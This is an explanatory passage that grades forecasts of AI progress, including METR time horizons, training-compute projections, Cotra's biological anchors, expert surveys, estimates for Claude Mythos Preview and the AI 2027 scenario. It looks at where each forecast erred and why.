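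On METR's newer task suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best horizon to about 5.9 hours by March 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, so the forecast was too low by a factor of almost three. With a σ of 0.95 and six past changes, that is about one typical error, and with a σ of 0.5 it is about two. The gap is therefore mildly to moderately surprising under the formula, though people often describe it as proof that AI progress has fundamentally changed.

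Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for a one-month horizon was about two years wide. For a date four years ahead, the random-walk formula gives an interval roughly three to five years wide. Their interval is narrower because they assumed that horizons vary around a fixed line.

### Two projections of training compute

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth of about 11.5× a year. OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years" and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon, but it did not forecast an end date. It also wrote that past trends could not show how long this one would last.

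| Growth assumption | Per year | Over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend | 11.5× | 27 million-fold |
| Frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI | 5× | 78,000-fold |
| Largest known run, 2017 to 2025 | 2.6× | 800-fold |
| OpenAI's trend for 1959 to 2012 (doubling every two years) | 1.4× | 11-fold |

Measured against language models, the 2018 trend was too high by a factor of about 350 over seven years. The third row compares AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which held the record in 2017 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, with xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26. By this comparison, the trend was too high by a factor of more than 30,000.

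The choice of series also determines whether the 2018 trend beat a simple baseline. For language models, a forecast that assumed a return to doubling every two years would have been much further off than OpenAI's trend, but for the record holders it would have been much closer.

The trend was too steep partly because the short data series ended with two outliers. AlphaGo Master, released in January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any system before it. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much again within the year, and nothing larger appeared for almost four years. A later fit to 31 models from the same period gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Over seven years, doubling every 6.2 months produces 12,000-fold growth and doubling every 2.8 months produces billion-fold growth, so the growth in language models was well inside the range.

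A forecaster in 2018 could also have checked the cost. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. If compute grows 11.5× a year and chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, the cost of the largest run rises 7.7× a year. At that rate, a cost of $5 million would have grown to match the world's entire annual hardware spending in about six years.

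In 2022, Epoch AI found that training compute had been doubling every six months. Its projection assumed that growth would gradually slow to something close to Moore's law, with a doubling about every 20 months. It gave a 75% weight to a scenario in which the fast trend could last about eight more years, 20% to one of about 12 years, and 5% to one of about 18. Epoch AI presented the results as projections, not predictions, and did not expect them to be especially accurate.

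The projection for the largest model in 2025 was 8 × 10^25 operations, with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used about six times the central figure and more than three times the top of the range. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the projection seems to refer to the start of each year, and growth of 5× a year amounts to a factor of 2.2 in half a year.

The range was also too narrow. Epoch AI's simulations varied the growth rates and the date of the slowdown, but each path was a smooth curve without year-to-year shocks. Those shocks make up the first term of Farmer and Lafond's formula, and that term dominates over short periods.

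Epoch AI's central projection has training compute growing about 3.6× a year from 2025 to 2030 and 2.4× a year in the 2030s. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has kept growing at 5× a year, faster than the projection assumed for either period. The assumed slowdown is still mostly untested, because most of it was due after 2030.

### The biological anchors

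Epoch AI made its projection to test Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. Cotra's estimates, called anchors, of the compute needed to train a brain-like system ranged from roughly 10^29 to more than 10^40 operations. Assuming no algorithmic progress, Epoch AI expected training runs to pass the lowest anchor in August 2030 and the median, about 10^34.4 operations, in August 2046.

If training compute kept growing 5× a year from Grok 4, it would pass the median anchor in 2036, a decade sooner. Counting algorithmic progress of 3.5× a year since 2020 would bring the date to about 2029. Both dates assume that companies can keep paying for such growth. Epoch AI designed its projection to question that assumption.

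No data point has yet tested the most important claim in Cotra's forecast, that brain-sized compute is the right requirement. AI systems already do a substantial share of research at some laboratories with about a thousand times less raw compute than even fairly modest anchors would suggest, without accounting for the systems' algorithms. But the anchors were for a system that could transform the whole economy. In 2020, Cotra's median date for such a system was 2050. In early 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of that year, and thought it much more likely in the following three to five years.

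### Predicting benchmark scores

David Owen of Epoch AI tested compute as a predictor of capability more directly in 2024, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* Owen fitted the relation between compute and benchmark scores on smaller models, then used it to predict the scores of models with ten times as much compute. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score across many tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, and by about 18 points for individual tasks. Averages are easier to predict because overestimates and underestimates on separate tasks partly cancel.

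At 5× a year, compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people whose forecasts for 2025 covered a similar period. Most were early in AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
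| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 40. Its skill score was 0.91 relative to the no-change forecast, which is an easy baseline to beat. The median forecast was too high for software fixes and too low for hacking.

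The revenue forecast was worse. Some of the error came from the $4.7 billion starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, and revenue grew 4.8× from there in a year. Many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning had extended growth of 2× to 3×, which would have given at most $19 billion even from that figure. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected it later, so accuracy on one-year benchmark questions is weak evidence of who is right about longer-term ones.

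### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. As she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours.

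Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Cotra did not take that figure literally, because METR has few long tasks, but the model solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, four times her median from a few weeks earlier and well outside her original range.

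Cotra also made ten forecasts about what AI would and wouldn't be able to do in 2026. She reviewed them five months early in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). One forecast was that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. At first she thought it had clearly failed, but she found the case more ambiguous when she looked closely.

The forecasts in a larger survey about 80% reliability soon looked too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

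The experts' median amounts to a doubling every seven months, almost exactly METR's original trend. Mythos Preview came close to that median within three weeks of the survey's opening, with more than seven months of the year left. METR had tested Mythos Preview in March and Anthropic had announced it before the survey opened, so the panel was partly forecasting an unpublished measurement. Over longer periods, the panel expected progress to slow sharply. Its median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability was 2030, which is one doubling about every 22 months from the 1.5-hour starting point. Even at seven months per doubling, models would go from Mythos Preview's figure to eight hours in less than a year.

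In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the same panel expected the best score on one test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute concluded that the experts were substantially underestimating progress.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had written in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, people should have expected it to take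 six to 18 months.

### Two forecasts of Claude Mythos's time horizon

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published benchmark scores but no METR time horizon. Two forecasters used capability indices to estimate the time horizon before METR's result came out.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) fitted the logarithm of the METR horizon against an index score for 19 models that had both. Mythos Preview scored 186.6, about 10 points above Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring of the 19. The horizon predicted for Mythos Preview depended on the choice of curve and on which models were included.

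| Curve | Models | Predicted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14 from the reasoning era | 16.4 hours |
| Quadratic | 14 from the reasoning era | 16.1 hours |
| Straight line | All 19 | 15.9 hours |
| Quadratic | All 19 | 27.1 hours |
| S-shaped | All 19 | 11.8 hours |
| Power law | All 19 | 10.1 hours |
| Cubic | All 19 | 7.7 hours |

Donahue settled on about 16 hours. The second forecaster got 87 hours with a different calculation, based on two straight lines that Anthropic had fitted to its own index. The lines met at an earlier model. If they met at Opus 4.6, released two months before, the index was now rising 4.28 times as fast. Two months at that pace equals about 8.6 months of normal progress, or 2.86 doublings at three months each. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that gives 87 hours.

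METR measured at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55, The Decoder reported, so the 87-hour forecast was too high. Its weak point was the slope, which came from little more than the gap between two models. Anthropic also gave a version in which the lines met at Opus 4.5, with a speed-up of 1.86. With that figure, the same arithmetic gives 28 hours, which is inside the interval. The forecaster had warned that the numbers were extremely uncertain and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

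METR's figure matches Donahue's prediction of 16 hours, but it is a lower limit, so the true horizon could be 16 hours or 40. METR's interval rules out only the lowest of Donahue's seven predictions. The 80% horizon is a better check because it was still within the range METR can measure. Donahue's preferred line gave 2.7 hours, close to METR's 3.1, although other curves gave anything from 0.9 to 4.3.

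Donahue's method predicted one test result for Mythos Preview from its benchmark scores, which were already public. This success supports the link between the index and the time horizon, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted those scores a year earlier.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the most detailed forecast with a published grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the forecast's own developers at the AI Futures Project, estimates that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%, but this gives compute more weight, because seven of the 15 predictions were about it.

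The accuracy of the predictions varied by category. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Compute grew mostly as expected. The 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of one of the project's trajectories, but at 0.66 times the pace of the one it originally published, which contained an error.

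The grade for 2025 is already out of date. It found progress furthest behind the scenario on how much AI speeds up AI research, which the scenario put at 1.9× by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated the actual figure at 1.7×. The scenario also had the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026, and Anthropic's reported run rate passed that in the summer. But the time horizon will probably fall behind. The forecast trajectory it matched in early 2026 reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year. To get there from 3.1 hours in March, the horizon would have to double every 1.7 months.

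The project's forecasts have moved back and forth in response. Its timelines grew longer during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then cut the estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, because new models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added coding speed-ups and revenue as alternatives to the time horizon, partly because no one knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation.

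The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside review, found three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two still open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade.

### Which errors were systematic

Forecasts that relied on a long-run average rate, including the seven-month trend and Cotra's January forecast, were too low in 2025 and 2026. Ge and colleagues' fitted plateau was lower still. Mythos Preview also came close to the survey panel's end-of-2026 median by May. Forecasts that put most of their weight on the latest jump were too high. OpenAI's 2018 trend ended with the AlphaGo programs, and the 87-hour forecast depended on one pair of models. *AI 2027* was also too fast overall in 2025, but because it assumed the speed-up from AI research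 would come sooner than it did.

This pattern is easier to see afterwards than to use in advance. A forecaster would have been badly wrong to trust the latest jump in early 2018, or to distrust the latest jump in early 2026. Technology forecasts in general don't err in a consistent direction either. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too optimistic for several decades, too low by about a factor of three, while AI experts have recently been too pessimistic about AI.

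The forecasts also far outnumber the independent tests of them. Those from Cotra, the survey panel and Donahue, along with the plateau forecast, were all checked against the same two measurements, of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. One company built both models within a few months, and METR tested both on a suite with almost no tasks long enough to test their limits. One surprise therefore made several forecasts look too low.

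In a random walk with known growth rates, the errors of two forecasts for the same date have a correlation of √(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ is the shorter forecast horizon and τ₂ the longer, because both forecasts miss every shock that happens after the later one is made. Forecasts for the end of 2026 made in mid-January and late April have horizons of 11.5 and 8.4 months, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.85. Farmer and Lafond's 8,212 forecasts overlap in the same way, which is why they tested their results against simulated data instead of treating each forecast as a separate trial.

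Two compute projections can be checked, each against one main outcome, and they missed in opposite directions. Almost no forecasts of capability several years ahead can be checked yet, because METR's first chart is less than two years old. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts and independent validation among the field's main weaknesses. Cotra, Todd and the AI Futures Project graded their own predictions, although each reported unflattering results.

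Some of the 2026 forecasts may never be scored precisely. Cotra's median of 24 hours and her revised guess of over 100 hours both exceed the 16 hours that METR's suite can reliably measure. METR also stresses that its error bars should be taken at face value, so even within the measurable range, forecasts that differ by less than a factor of two will usually look equally accurate.
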